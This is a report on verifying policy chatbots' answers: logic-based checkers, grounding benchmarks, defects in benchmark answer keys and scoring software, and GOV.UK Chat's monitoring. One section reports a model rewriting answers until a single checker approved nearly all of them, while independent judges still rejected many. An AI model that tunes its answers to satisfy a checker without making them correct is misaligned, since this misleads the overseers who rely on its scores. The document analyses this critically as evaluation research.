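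AWS points out that in this kind of logic, every rule applies at once and none takes precedence. Someone therefore has to write each exception into the general rule, in this case by adding "and the airline did not deny boarding". The leave policy would have the same problem if a model translated section 3 as "nobody outside the immediate family gets paid leave". That translation contradicts section 7, so every question about a grandparent would return "impossible".

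An "impossible" verdict at least alerts the employer to the problem. But if the translation missed section 7 altogether, the tool could mark the correct answer of 1 day as invalid and supply a proof. AWS now generates a report that links each rule to the sentences it came from and scores how much of the document the rules cover, which could help an expert notice the missing section.

AWS's *Automated Reasoning checks in Amazon Bedrock Guardrails add new policy refinement workflows* (2026) describes a newer feature that can change the policy model automatically until it passes the customer's tests. This saves work, but the employer should hold back some tests to measure the result, as with an LLM judge.

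### Rewriting answers until they pass

The tool's explanations can also help a model rewrite a rejected answer. Three rounds of rewriting raised the share of answers the tool judged valid from 10.8 to 43.9 percent on policies from six businesses. Most of the gain came from answers that had left out a condition. For example, a chatbot that had offered "up to 5 days" for a brother could add "if you have at least 12 months' service". Rewriting helped less when the policy model lacked a variable, because the fault was then in the rules.

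The increase does not prove that the answers improved, because the same tool judged the new versions. In another experiment, on the adapted ConditionalQA pairs, a model rewrote each answer up to ten times, following one checker's feedback until that checker approved it. Other checkers then judged the final versions.

The single LLM judge approved 42.0 percent of the original answers, 94.6 percent after one round and 99.8 percent after ten. But the panel of three judges rejected about 44 percent of the final answers, and a judge using a prompt from FACTS Grounding rejected 19 percent. The single judge also approved answers to all 14 questions that human annotators had marked as unanswerable from the page.

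With feedback from Automated Reasoning checks, the tool approved only 23.6 percent of the final answers, including 1 of the 14 unanswerable ones. Bayless and colleagues correctly conclude that it is the most cautious of the checkers. But their figures imply that the panel rejected about 53 of the 123 answers the tool approved, or 43 percent, almost the same share as for the single judge. By the panel's standard, the tool approved fewer bad answers only because it approved fewer answers overall. The result on unanswerable questions is better evidence for the tool because it relies on human labels, but it covers only 14 questions.

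An employer that uses a checker's feedback to rewrite answers should have a different checker, or a person, assess the results.

### PolicyGuard

Automated Reasoning checks rely on models to translate whole answers into logic. Malik, Singh and Azad (2026), at Fujitsu, give models a narrower task in *PolicyGuard*, which checks whether contracts follow a company's internal guidelines. A model turns each guideline into a logical rule and a list of true-or-false questions. For each contract, a model answers the questions from the relevant clauses, and a solver applies the rule to the answers.

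One rule flags non-disclosure agreements that treat too much information as confidential. It needs the answers to five questions:

- *W*: Does the definition of confidential information include written information?
- *K*: Must written information carry a confidentiality mark to qualify?
- *S*: Does the definition include spoken information?
- *N*: Must someone confirm spoken information in writing for it to qualify?
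- *X*: Does the agreement waive marking altogether?

The rule flags the agreement if (*W* and not *K*) or (*S* and not *N*) or *X*. An employer could use the same method to check whether a managers' guide agrees with its leave policy.

Experts can correct one part of a rule without changing the rest. For example, one question was whether information had to be marked "at the time of disclosure", which wrongly added a timing requirement. Rewording the question fixed the error and left the rule as it was.

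Malik and colleagues tested 95 guidelines on five contracts, which gave 475 decisions. PolicyGuard was right on 93.4 percent, compared with about 76 percent for the best ordinary prompt. Always answering "compliant" would have scored 86.5 percent, so the F1 score for finding violations is more informative than accuracy. F1 was 73.7 for PolicyGuard and 42.9 for the best prompts, which raised many false alarms. Over ten runs, PolicyGuard gave the same decision every time in 97.0 percent of cases.

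Some of the improvement came from clearer rules, since adding the rewritten rules to an ordinary prompt raised accuracy from 76.1 to 84.4 percent without a solver. PolicyGuard's advantage was also smaller against a stronger competitor. On 40 of the guidelines and four contracts, PolicyGuard running Sonnet 4.5 had an F1 score of 70.8, against 65.4 for Anthropic's Claude Cowork running the newer Opus 4.6. All the documents came from one company and are confidential, so other researchers cannot repeat the test.

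### Policy-as-logic

The system in *Policy-as-Logic*, by Nair and colleagues, works out the answer itself instead of checking one that a chatbot has written. Claude Opus 4.7 translates the policy into rules once. Another model, which doesn't see the policy, then reads each question and fills in a list of facts, such as the weight of each bag. A solver applies the rules to those facts.

The researchers tried this with four open models and compared it with putting the policy in the prompt:

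| Task | Accuracy with the policy in the prompt | Accuracy with Policy-as-logic |
|---|---|---|
| Airline baggage fees | 1–38% | 61–100% |
| Income tax | 0–10% | 31% |
| Basketball salary rules | 12–39% | 36–50% |
| Workplace conduct | 95–96% | 93–97% |

The gain on baggage fees is large, but the comparison favors the system. The prompted models' replies averaged fewer than 70 tokens, which leaves little room to show a calculation. The models might have done much better if they had been prompted to work through the fees step by step.

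All four models scored 31 percent on income tax, even though they differ greatly in size. This suggests that most of the errors came from gaps in the translated rules, which the models shared, rather than from mistakes about the facts. Reading the questions more accurately would not fix errors caused by those gaps.

On baggage fees, the smallest model, Granite-4.1 8B, scored 61 percent, well below the others. The solver's arithmetic did not protect against mistakes the model made in recording the facts. In one baggage case, the model recorded a flight from Wuhan to Portland as starting in the United States, so the solver applied domestic fees and gave $2,249 instead of $2,314. In a tax question, it misread one digit of a business's receipts, which changed the result by $1,956.

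Logic did not help with workplace conduct, where the rules are simple but a model has to decide whether a message breaks them. Granite classed as unsafe a reminder that vaping before meetings breaks the rules, apparently because it mentioned vaping. Token use also varied by policy. Nair and colleagues report that the system used about a tenth as many tokens, which is true for baggage fees, but it used over 40 percent as many for tax and nearly twice as many for workplace conduct.

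Policy-as-logic uses answer set programming, a form of logic that allows defaults. A general rule can hold unless another rule makes an exception, so a case like denied boarding need not produce a contradiction. But the solver can also apply a default when the question leaves out a fact. If a question about a brother's death doesn't mention length of service, the solver might treat the employee as qualifying. Automated Reasoning checks would return "satisfiable" and identify the missing condition, which is safer for an employer checking answers.

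### Testing whether the translation is faithful

*Faithful Autoformalization via Roundtrip Verification and Repair* (Amrollahi, Lopez and Barrett, 2026) proposes a way to test translated rules without a reference translation. A model translates a rule into logic, the logic back into English, and that English into logic again. A solver then checks whether the two logical versions are equivalent. If they aren't, at least one step changed the meaning.

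Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.2 were tested on 227 rules from Texas traffic and wildlife law. On the first attempt, the two versions of a rule matched in only 45 to 67 percent of cases, depending on the model and the area of law. When a model identified the step that had failed and redid it, the figure rose to between 79 and 95 percent.

The rules that no method could fix had features that are common in policies. Some combined several conditions with "and" and "or", and some had a numerical limit that depended on another fact. Others contained exceptions, which could become positive statements in the English version and then have the opposite meaning when translated back into logic.

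Two matching translations can both be wrong. If the first translation of section 7 drops the 12-month condition, the English version will lack it too, and so will the second translation. According to an entailment model, about 16 percent of the matching rules had changed in meaning. That figure is approximate because the model makes mistakes on legal text.

Agreement between separate translations has similar limits. Hou, Erata and colleagues (2026), in *Stratified Consistency Distillation for Natural Language Formalization*, grouped a model's translations of the same text by meaning. The largest group was likely to be right when it was much larger than the rest, but it was no longer reliable when the translations were spread across several groups. This supports withholding a verdict when translations disagree, as Automated Reasoning checks do.

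### Policies that resist translation

*Closing the Loop* (2026) describes rules on deadlines, tax and eligibility as good candidates for translation into logic. It contrasts them with the philosopher H. L. A. Hart's example of a rule against vehicles in a park, which clearly covers cars but may or may not cover bicycles. *Implementing Computational Law in Wolfram Language for the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) argues that words like "reasonable" and "good faith" are hard to translate because they are meant to leave room for context.

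Most of the leave policy is suitable, but an employer could have trouble with provisions like these:

| Feature | Example | What can go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Discretion | "A manager may grant further unpaid leave." | A rule that treats "may grant" as "grants" would approve "You can take another week." |
| Vague term | "Partner" in section 3 | A model has to decide whether a fiancé counts before the solver can do anything. |
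| Table | Days of leave by grade and length of service | Misreading one column heading makes a whole set of rules wrong. |
| Cross-reference | "Paid at the rate in the payroll policy" | The rules cannot settle the pay unless someone translates the payroll policy too. |

A translation can handle discretion by leaving the outcome open, so that "you can take another week" and "you cannot" are both satisfiable. The answer "You can ask your manager" needs a separate variable for whether the employee may ask.

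Vague terms are harder to translate because the logic doesn't show where the model made a judgement. *Know Your Limits* (2026) found that models working with formal versions of legal text introduce assumptions that the text does not state. Experts can prevent some of this by putting their interpretation in a variable's description, for example that "parent" includes a step-parent. But employees don't see those descriptions, so the employer should add the interpretation to the policy as well.

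Bayless and colleagues say that tables and cross-references are among the things that are hard to translate accurately without expert correction. Correction is harder for long documents. One 274-page document produced 1,467 rules and 1,968 variables, far more than an expert could easily review. The AWS product accepts at most 50,000 characters per document, according to AWS's *What are Automated Reasoning checks in Amazon Bedrock Guardrails?*, so an employer would have to translate a long handbook in sections and merge the results.

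Translation can also reveal unnoticed ambiguities. In *By Their Fruits You Will Know Them*, Vernie and Grabmair (2026) had nine leading models translate ten provisions of EU law, then used a solver to find cases where the translations led to different outcomes. They turned some of these cases into realistic scenarios for a legal expert to examine, and found that some of the differences reflected real disagreements among legal commentators. For the leave policy, the solver could produce the case of an employee who reaches 12 months' service between the death and the first day of leave, which would show that it is unclear when to count the 12 months.

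## What benchmark scores show, and errors in their answer keys

An organisation choosing a model for its policy chatbot can compare how different models scored on the same benchmark questions. Some benchmarks use LLM judges to decide whether answers are supported, so the judges' errors affect the scores. Others compare answers with an answer key, which can also contain errors.

### FACTS Grounding

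Google's FACTS Grounding benchmark measures whether a model's answers are supported by a document it was given. *The FACTS Grounding Leaderboard* (Jacovi, Wang and colleagues, 2025) describes its 1,719 examples, 860 public and 859 private. Each has a document of up to 32,000 tokens, a request, and an instruction to answer only from the document. The documents come from the web and cover finance, technology, retail, medicine and law. One document is about how US courts apply a limit on medical marijuana prosecutions, and the request is "What did the first circuit conclude?" Fact-finding requests like this make up 31.6 percent of the total, according to Google DeepMind (2024).

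Several LLM judges score each response in two stages:

1. They decide whether the response addresses the request. If it doesn't, it fails.
2. Each judge decides whether the response as a whole is grounded in the prompt.

A judge's score for a model is the share of responses that pass, and the model's final score is the average across the judges.

The first stage screens out evasive responses because the score, like the support rate, would otherwise reward models for saying very little. For example, a model asked why a company's revenue fell in the third quarter could reply that the company faced challenges that affected its revenue. The financial report would support this, but the reply does not explain the fall. The screening is lenient, since the first version disqualified a response only if all three judges agreed that it did not meet the request. An answer that omits one important condition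 could still pass.

When the benchmark launched in December 2024, Gemini 2.0 Flash Experimental led with 83.6 percent. Before the screening, Gemini 1.5 Flash had been slightly ahead.

### Version 2 and later scores

Version 2, released in December 2025, kept the same examples but changed the judges and their prompt. Cheng, Jacovi and colleagues (2025), in *The FACTS Leaderboard*, replaced Gemini 1.5 Pro, GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet with Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-5. They also published a companion test, FACTS Parametric, which asks factual questions without supplying a document. These are the results for 7 of the 15 models they tested:

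| Model | Grounding | Knowledge without a document |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 74.2% | 63.2% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 69.9% | 30.7% |
| GPT-5 | 69.6% | 55.8% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 69.0% | 76.4% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 62.1% | 30.6% |
| GPT-5.1 | 50.0% | 43.2% |
| o3 | 36.2% | 57.1% |

More factual knowledge does not make a model better at keeping to a document. OpenAI's o3 scored far higher than Claude Opus 4.5 on factual knowledge but much lower on grounding. Newer models did not always score higher on grounding either. Gemini 3 Pro scored below Gemini 2.5 Pro, and GPT-5.1 scored well below GPT-5.

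By March 2026, GPT-5.2 had the highest score, 76.2 percent, according to The Aggregate Digest's *AI Benchmark Digest* (2026), a newsletter. That is only 2 points above Gemini 2.5 Pro's earlier score, which had a margin of error of 2 points. Developers have since released newer models, so these scores are a poor guide to the models an organisation would buy now.

Scores from the two versions are not comparable, and it may be unclear which version a published score comes from. For example, *Thomson* (2026), a paper about a new model, describes a FACTS Grounding score that combines three judges, as version 1 did, even though version 2 had been out for months.

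### How the judges affect the scores

Both teams tested their judges on responses that people had labelled. The published results give or imply these error rates:

| Judge | False approval rate | False rejection rate |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 1.5 Pro (version 1) | 56% | 5% |
| GPT-4o (version 1) | 32% | 17% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet (version 1) | 45% | 11% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash (version 2) | 51% | 17% |
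| GPT-5 (version 2) | 32% | 27% |

The version 2 judges agreed with the human labels 76 and 72 percent of the time. A judge that approved every response would have agreed with 79 percent of the labels but caught no errors.

If the judges made errors at these rates on the benchmark itself, a model that gave only grounded responses would score about 78 percent in version 2 and about 89 percent in version 1. Stricter judges may therefore explain much of the fall in the top score from 83.6 to 74.2 percent. GPT-5.2's 76.2 percent would be close to the highest possible score.

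This calculation is rough because the judges' error rates probably differ between models. By the same calculation, a model with no grounded responses would score about 42 percent, yet o3 scored 36.2 percent. It is safer to use the scores to compare models than to estimate the share of answers that are grounded.

Even comparisons between models can be unfair if the judges rate their own answers too highly. In version 1, models rated their own responses 3.23 percent higher on average than other models' responses. Version 2 has no judge from Anthropic, and its two judges came second and third among the 15 models. Those rankings may be accurate, but an employer choosing between a Claude model and a GPT model should not rely on a small difference in score.

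### What the score does not show about a particular policy

FACTS Grounding leaves out much of what makes policies difficult:

- **Reasoning.** The people who wrote the requests avoided any that needed expert knowledge, mathematics or logical reasoning. A question that requires applying an exception or calculating a deadline may be harder than anything in the benchmark.
- **Length.** The documents average about 2,500 tokens, although a few are much longer. A staff handbook could be many times that length.
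- **Choice of document.** Each request comes with the right document. The model does not have to find the governing policy or notice that a newer version has replaced it.
- **Familiarity.** The documents were on the web, so models may have seen them in training, unlike an employer's unpublished policy.

A good score is a reason to try a model, but the employer still needs to test it on questions about its own policies.

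*GaRAGe* (Sorodoc, Ribeiro and colleagues, 2025) covers one of these gaps by testing how models handle search results of mixed relevance. It has 2,366 questions and more than 35,000 retrieved passages, which people marked for relevance. A model should base its answer only on the relevant passages, and decline to answer if there are none. No model scored above 60 percent for basing answers on relevant passages, and none declined more than 31 percent of the questions it should have declined. The models tended to summarise whatever the search had returned. A leave chatbot that did the same could mix the rules for agency workers into an answer for an employee.

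### Benchmarks built on rules and policies

Benchmarks built on policies usually compare a model's decision with an answer key. Of those in the table below, OpenExempt, DeonticBench and PolicyGuardBench date from 2026.

| Benchmark | What the model receives | What it has to work out |
|---|---|---|
| ConditionalQA | A UK government page and a person's situation | The answer and any conditions on it, or that the page has no answer |
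| RuleArena Tax | US tax forms and a taxpayer's figures | The tax owed or the refund due |
| OpenExempt | Laws on bankruptcy and a list of a debtor's property | How much of the property creditors cannot take |
| DeonticBench | Statutes or immigration rules, and the facts of a case | An amount of tax, a yes or no, or the result of an appeal |
| PolicyGuardBench | A policy and a summary of an AI agent's actions | Whether the actions broke the policy |

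ConditionalQA is the benchmark whose questions are most like an employee's question about leave. It draws on 652 government pages and has 2,338 training questions, 285 development questions and 804 test questions. The answers to the test questions are not public, so researchers often use the development set. In that set, 143 questions have yes-or-no answers, 128 have answers taken from the page and 14 have no answer on the page. Of the answers, 63 are correct only under certain conditions.

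Xiao and Cai tested three recent models on the development set: Anthropic's Haiku 5.5, OpenAI's GPT-6 Luna and Google's Gemma 4 31B. Haiku scored 58.6 percent on the wording of its answers, but 34.6 percent when the score also covered the conditions. The other two models also lost more than 12 points. This fits earlier evidence that models tend to omit conditions or get them wrong. But the absolute scores may understate the models' ability, because the scoring requires an exact match in wording and some answers in the key are wrong.

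### Four kinds of defect

Xiao and Cai audited nine benchmarks, including the five in the table, and found four kinds of defect:

- The answer key contradicts the policy.
- A program supplied with the benchmark applies the rules wrongly but still reaches an accepted answer.
- The scoring software rejects right answers, or accepts wrong or incomplete ones.
- The text given to the model does not support the answer in the key.

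When a benchmark's answer key is wrong, a model can lose marks for following the policy correctly or gain them for an answer the policy does not support. Xiao and Cai measured the effect on scores by rescoring the models' saved responses after correcting a benchmark. The responses stayed the same, so any change in the score came from the correction.

### A tax key that contradicts its own form

In RuleArena Tax, one line of the form tells the taxpayer to subtract credits from tax and, "If zero or less, enter -0-". These credits can reduce the tax to zero but cannot turn it into a refund. The program that produced the answer key left out this rule. In one case, the tax before credits was $7,102 and the credits came to $8,192:

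| Step | Answer key | With the rule applied |
|---|---|---|
| Tax minus credits | −$1,090 | $0 |
| Other taxes minus payments | $703 | $703 |
| Result | −$387 (a refund of $387) | $703 owed |

Haiku 5.5 correctly answered that the taxpayer owed $703, and the benchmark marked it wrong.

Applying the rule to all 300 cases changed 27 answers in the key. Accepted responses rose from 209 to 224 for Haiku, from 241 to 261 for Luna and from 195 to 220 for Gemma. Haiku's lead over Gemma shrank from 14 cases to 4, so the faulty key had caused most of the apparent difference between them.

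Rerunning the original program would not have revealed the mistake, because it would have produced the same answers. Someone had to compare the calculation with the form. The corrected key may also be wrong. In all 300 cases, the program assumes zero for an entry on another form that the benchmark does not supply, and Xiao and Cai kept that assumption.

### Errors that cancel out

A program can reach the correct answer despite a mistake in its working. DeonticBench supplies a program with each case that is meant to apply the law step by step. In one tax case, Alice supports her father, Bob, and the law allows $2,000 for the taxpayer and $2,000 for each dependent. The program counts Bob twice and leaves out Alice, but the total is still $4,000, which is an accepted answer. Xiao and Cai found faults in 20 of the benchmark's programs. Most of these faults did not change the answer in the program's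 own case, but they could cause wrong answers if someone reused the program for other cases or trained a model on it.

Errors in intermediate steps can also mislead a model directly. OpenExempt gives models some intermediate amounts as already solved. In one case, the supplied step limits an exemption to $4,450 of a car's value, but the final answer in the key uses the same exemption to protect the full $8,200.

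Xiao and Cai tested the effect of such steps on 69 cases adapted from the benchmark, adding assumptions so that each case had one right answer. Haiku got 50 right with the original steps, 68 with corrected ones and 69 with none. Luna and Gemma were affected much less, getting 66 and 65 right with the original steps and all 69 with none. Each model answered only once under each condition, so small differences could be due to chance. Still, an employer that puts worked examples in a chatbot's prompt should check them as carefully as the policy itself.

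### Scoring software that rejects right answers

LegalBench, a collection of legal tests, includes 96 questions about how much tax someone owes. Its scoring software is meant to accept any answer within about 10 percent of the key. But it deletes decimal points before reading the number, so when the key is $259,487, it reads "$259,487.13" as 25,948,713 and rejects it. It would accept "$2,594.87", about a hundredth of the right amount.

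The software also rejects every answer when the correct amount is zero. It divides the model's number by the key's number plus 0.1 and accepts the answer if the result is between 0.9 and 1.1. When the key is zero, the model's number would have to be between 0.09 and 0.11, which excludes every whole number, including the correct answer of zero.

Xiao and Cai corrected the two faults one after the other and rescored the same responses:

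| Model | Accepted by the original software | Decimal points kept | Zero answers also fixed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Haiku 5.5 | 8 of 96 | 87 | 91 |
| GPT-6 Luna | 9 of 96 | 83 | 87 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 8 of 96 | 84 | 88 |

Together, the corrections raised acceptance by more than 80 percentage points for every model. Luna fell from first place to last. The decimal fault had the largest effect because most of the responses gave an amount in dollars and cents.

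ConditionalQA's scoring software can make scores too high because it leaves a question out of the average if the model's answer is missing. A model therefore scores better by failing to answer than by answering wrongly. Luna returned no usable answer to 24 of the 285 questions, and Gemma returned none to 53, because their output was not in the required format. Counting these as failures lowered Luna's score from 52.3 to 47.9 percent and Gemma's from 58.0 to 47.2 percent. Haiku answered every question, so its score did not change.

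Software can also check the wrong part of an answer. In a simulated office task from TheAgentCompany, an AI agent has to tell three managers what their equipment requests cost and whether each department's $10,000 budget covers them. Xiao and Cai wrote test replies with the right totals but the opposite conclusions about the budgets, and the software gave them full marks. A test on leave policy could make the same mistake if it searched only for "1 day", because it would accept the answer "You are not entitled to the 1 day for grandparents."

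### Answers the text does not support

One ConditionalQA question uses the page on workplace grievances quoted earlier. Lucy can bring a colleague or union representative to her meeting, and her employer's procedure may also allow a family member or Citizens Advice worker. The question asks who, besides a colleague or union representative, can attend if the employer's policy allows it.

The supported answer is a family member or a Citizens Advice worker, with no further condition, because the question already assumes the employer's permission. A model that read the question properly would lose marks, because the key lists all four people, including the two that the question excludes, and makes the Citizens Advice worker's inclusion depend on the employer's procedure.

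Another question in the benchmark asks who can go with Lucy to the same meeting. All four people belong in that answer, and the employer's procedure matters for both the family member and the Citizens Advice worker. A reviewer who checked the key only against the page could easily miss the error, because all four people appear there.

In other cases, the model does not receive the rule it needs. One LegalBench question asks whether Alice owes $24,056 in tax under a particular section. The full law supports a "yes", but the extract given to the model stops just before the tax rates, so a model could get this right only by remembering the rates or guessing.

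Xiao and Cai found 279 groups of records in PolicyGuardBench that have the same policy, actions and instructions but conflicting labels. Some are in the test set, where a model that always gives the same answer to the same input must disagree with at least 61 of the 11,545 labels, or about 0.5%. The conflicts do not show which labels are wrong, and the summaries may have left out details that distinguished the original cases.

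### Limits of the audit

The audit does not show how common errors are in policy benchmarks, because Xiao and Cai chose benchmarks whose data and software they could inspect, and often examined selected cases instead of a random sample. Some checks covered every record, such as the search for conflicting labels in PolicyGuardBench, but each count applies only to the defect and release checked. A question the audit did not flag may still have a wrong answer.

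Language models helped compare the answers with the policies, and no tax or employment specialists reviewed the results. Anyone can check the clearest findings, such as that the tax program omits a line of the form or that the software deletes decimal points. Findings that depend on how a text is interpreted are less certain. Xiao and Cai rejected some of their own suspected errors. In one case, a person asked whether they could request permission to appeal, and the key's "yes" was right because the question was about making the request, not whether it would succeed.

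The audit also did not rescore earlier studies. For example, the results on translating policies into logic are based on questions adapted from ConditionalQA, but nobody has measured how much the errors in ConditionalQA's answer key affected them.

### Testing an answer key

An employer that writes its own test questions can make the same mistakes. It can find many of them before testing the chatbot:

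1. **Record the basis for each answer.** For the question about the grandmother, the key should give the answer "1 day", the sections that support it and the version of the policy. An answer with no clause to support it needs another look.
2. **Have a second expert answer the questions without seeing the key.** If the two disagree, they should reread the question as well as the policy, since the question may exclude an answer or supply a condition.
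3. **Check what the chatbot will see.** If a test supplies only an extract, the extract must contain every rule, definition and exception that the answer needs.
4. **Look for duplicates.** Identical questions with different answers mean that one answer is wrong or that a fact is missing.
5. **Score the key against itself.** Every answer in the key should get full marks. LegalBench's tax key would have scored only 92 out of 96 on this test, which would have exposed the problem with zero.
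6. **Try other correct wordings.** "1 day", "one day" and "1.0 days" should all pass. Software that deletes decimal points would read the last one as 10 days. The test should also include an employee who is due no paid leave, so that the right answer is zero.
7. **Try answers that should fail.** These could give 5 days instead of 1, leave out the 12 months' service, or state the right number but deny that the employee can have it. A blank answer should fail too, and should stay in the total.
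8. **Read a sample of the chatbot's results.** The sample should include answers that passed, because two mistakes can cancel out. If the chatbot disagrees with the key, the reviewer should consider that the key may be wrong.

The employer should keep the chatbot's answers along with the version of the answer key and scoring software used to score them. If it later corrects the key or the software, it can rescore the saved answers. If it changes a question or the policy text, it has to run the chatbot again.

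## Checking answers in a running service

Tests before launch cannot include every question people will ask, so an organisation also has to check answers once its chatbot is in use. GOV.UK Chat, the UK government's assistant, is a good example because its team at the Government Digital Service (GDS) has published a lot about its methods. The chatbot uses RAG to answer questions from government guidance. *DSIT*, the system's official transparency record from October 2025, reports that the collection contains about 100,000 web pages, which software splits by heading into roughly 700,000 chunks. GDS added the chatbot to the GOV.UK app in March 2026 and officially launched it in May.

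### The six criteria

In *Developing GOV.UK Chat* (2026), GDS lists six criteria for judging the system. A chatbot for the leave policy could fail them in these ways:

| Criterion | What it requires | Example of a failure |
|---|---|---|
| Groundedness | The answer strictly follows the content that the search retrieved. | "You will need a death certificate." |
| Factual accuracy | Every fact agrees with GOV.UK sources. | The search misses section 7, and the chatbot says there is no leave for a grandparent. |
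| Factual completeness | The answer includes all the necessary details. | "You can take 1 day", without the 14-day limit. |
| Relevance and answer rate | The chatbot addresses the question and handles out-of-scope questions correctly. | It declines a question that the policy answers. |
| Reliability | Performance and answers are consistent. | It tells one employee 1 day and another 5 days in the same circumstances. |
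| Reputational safety | The chatbot avoids inappropriate or inaccurate content. | It replies to a bereaved employee with a joke. |

An answer is grounded if the chunks the model received support it, and factually accurate if it agrees with the content on GOV.UK. An answer can therefore be grounded but inaccurate if the search missed an exception.

"Factual accuracy" is narrower than factual correctness, because GDS also checks it against GOV.UK pages. If a page gives the wrong fee, an answer that repeats the fee will pass. Unlike the leave policy, government guidance usually describes legal rules instead of creating them, so it can simplify them or leave something out. Tax Adviser's *The new GOV.UK chatbot* (2026) points out that the chatbot's sources don't include the manuals of HMRC, the UK tax authority. An answer could meet GDS's definition of accuracy and still omit a point that appears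 only in those manuals.

### Three layers of checking

The first layer is automated testing, for which GDS has sets of questions paired with an "ideal answer". LLM judges score the chatbot's answers for groundedness, relevance, factual precision and factual recall. ITPro's *UK government trials chatbots in bid to bolster small business support* reports that content designers, who write and edit government web pages, wrote example answers for this purpose during the first pilot.

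*Repository*, the documentation for GDS's testing tools, describes tests for individual components. For example, one component decides whether a message is a greeting, a request for advice or a question that guidance can answer. Testing components separately makes faults easier to find. If the search returned the right page but the answer is wrong, the problem is probably in the model or its instructions.

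In the second layer, people read the chatbot's conversations. Content designers and subject-matter experts from GDS and other departments assess the answers, and HMRC experts scored some for accuracy. Other specialists try to provoke harmful replies.

The third layer is live monitoring, in which software tracks conversations continuously and flags possible problems for a person to review. This can reveal questions nobody thought to test. But the software will miss errors it doesn't recognise, so people also need to read some conversations it did not flag.

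### A test that passed without any sources

An automated score may not measure what its name suggests. chaecramb (2025), in *Add faithfulness metric*, proposed a new test for GOV.UK Chat's public code. A language model extracts facts from the sources and claims from the answer, then marks each claim "yes", "no" or "idk" (I don't know). The score is the share of claims not marked "no":

faithfulness score = (supported claims + claims not addressed) ÷ all claims

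The earlier reply about a grandmother had a support rate of 2/4, but its faithfulness score would be 3/4, because the policy contradicted only one of its four claims. A chatbot could invent a paragraph of requirements and still score 100 percent, as long as the sources didn't contradict any of them. The score helps find contradictions, but it doesn't show that the sources support an answer.

This also makes it hard to notice when the test is broken. In the example that chaecramb posted, the chatbot explained how to apply for a passport, and the model extracted ten claims from the answer. The model had received no source text, so it marked "idk" for every claim it judged. The test still gave the answer a score of 1.0, explaining that it "fully aligns with the retrieval context". After the developers had added the test to the main code, another developer traced the problem to a command that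 looked for the sources in a database before they had been saved there.

The fault was in a command for testing one question at a time, so it does not show that GDS's published accuracy figures are wrong. Before relying on a checker, an organisation should confirm that ordinary answers fail when the source document is empty or unrelated, a simple test that would have exposed this fault.

### What the pilots found

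GDS ran two public pilots, which it describes in *5 things we learned testing GOV.UK Chat* (2026):

| | Web pilot | App pilot |
|---|---|---|
| Users | 10,136 | 641 |
| Questions asked | 23,838 | 2,670 |
| Answers reviewed | 1,084 question-answer pairs, scored by hand | Answers to 1,338 in-scope questions |

GDS reports that accuracy rose from 76 percent at its "earliest benchmark" to 90 percent, and that the chatbot now answers 88 percent of in-scope questions. If both newer figures apply to the same questions, about 79 percent of in-scope questions received an accurate answer (0.88 × 0.90).

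Assessors rated an answer as accurate only if it met all the standards for published government content, and many of the answers rated inaccurate dealt with only part of the question. The 90 percent therefore seems to combine accuracy with completeness, even though they are separate items in the six criteria. An employer should report the two separately, because leaving out a phone number is very different from giving the wrong number of days.

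GDS doesn't say how many answers the 90 percent is based on. If GDS checked all 1,338 answers from the app pilot, the margin of error would be under 2 percentage points, but with 100 answers it would be about 6. GDS used experts and automated tools, but it doesn't report how many answers each assessed, how often the experts agreed or how often the tools were wrong.

The improvement is also hard to measure precisely. *Artificial Intelligence* (Vallance, 2024), a minister's answer to a parliamentary question, puts accuracy at 80 percent in the first user test in November 2023, which doesn't match the 76 percent. The two figures may come from different questions or marking. GDS says the chatbot is more accurate than popular consumer assistants on questions about government, but doesn't give their scores.

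The most important omission is how serious the errors were. In *Answers in seconds, 24/7* (2026), GDS reports that more than 7,800 people asked over 15,000 questions in the weeks after the March release, with "the same level of performance" as in the pilot. At 90 percent accuracy, up to 1,500 answers could have been inaccurate. Some would have been trivial errors, but others could have led people to miss a payment or a deadline.

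### Reports since the launch

The Low Incomes Tax Reform Group tested the chatbot on common tax questions in May 2026. LITRG's *The new GOV.UK chatbot* (2026) describes one good answer, one wrong answer and one that could mislead:

- Asked whether £5,000 of bank interest meant filing a tax return, the chatbot correctly gave the £10,000 threshold and mentioned that other factors could still require a return.
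- Asked about giving a house to a sister, it said that no capital gains tax would arise. Tax law generally treats a gift as a sale at market value, so there may be tax to pay.
- Asked by someone with a £33,000 pension whether they had to give back their heating payment, it began "No". The rule depends on total taxable income, with a threshold of £35,000, so other income could change the answer. The reply went on to suggest checking this, but a reader might stop at the first sentence.

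LITRG found lower accuracy than GDS had reported, but acknowledges that its sample was much smaller and covered only tax. Its account of the capital gains answer also does not show whether the search missed the relevant guidance or the model misread it. GDS would need to know this to fix the problem.

Public Sector Network's *The model is not the service* describes a similar omission found by The Times. A person earning £99,000 asked whether a £1,000 rise would affect their tax-free childcare. The chatbot reportedly replied that they would remain eligible, without mentioning that people lose eligibility when their expected adjusted net income exceeds £100,000. The answer might have been right, since the rise would bring their salary to exactly £100,000. But the person could have had other income, and would not have known that another small rise could end their eligibility.

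These tests used a few questions chosen by journalists and tax specialists, so they cannot give an overall error rate. They show that the chatbot left out information it should have included on a subject many people ask about.

Another government department's experience suggests that a pilot can understate a tool's error rate in service. The Home Office uses two tools based on GPT-4o in asylum cases, one to summarise interviews and one to answer caseworkers' questions about country policy. In the pilot of the summary tool, 9 percent of summaries were inaccurate or incomplete. Open Rights Group's *The Use of ChatGPT in Asylum Decisions* (October 2026) reports that spot checks since then have found higher error rates. It also reports that experts checked only 0.3 percent of the summaries produced between April and July, and that nobody routinely checks the policy tool's text. The group campaigns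 against AI in immigration decisions, but it based these findings on ministers' answers and freedom of information requests.

### What to do when an answer fails a check

A service that checks answers before sending them needs a rule for those that fail. There are five main options:

| Response | Example for the leave policy | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
| Block the answer | "I can't answer that." | Employees lose good answers that the checker wrongly rejected. |
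| Rewrite it | The model replaces 5 days with 1 day, and the checker reads the new version. | The employee waits longer, and the new answer may satisfy the checker without being right. |
| Answer in part | "You can take 1 day's leave. The policy doesn't say what evidence you need." | The employee may overlook what is missing. |
| Ask for clarification | "How long have you worked here?" | The employee has to reply, and may give up. |
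| Pass it to a person | HR receives the question and the conversation. | Staff spend time on it, and the employee waits. |

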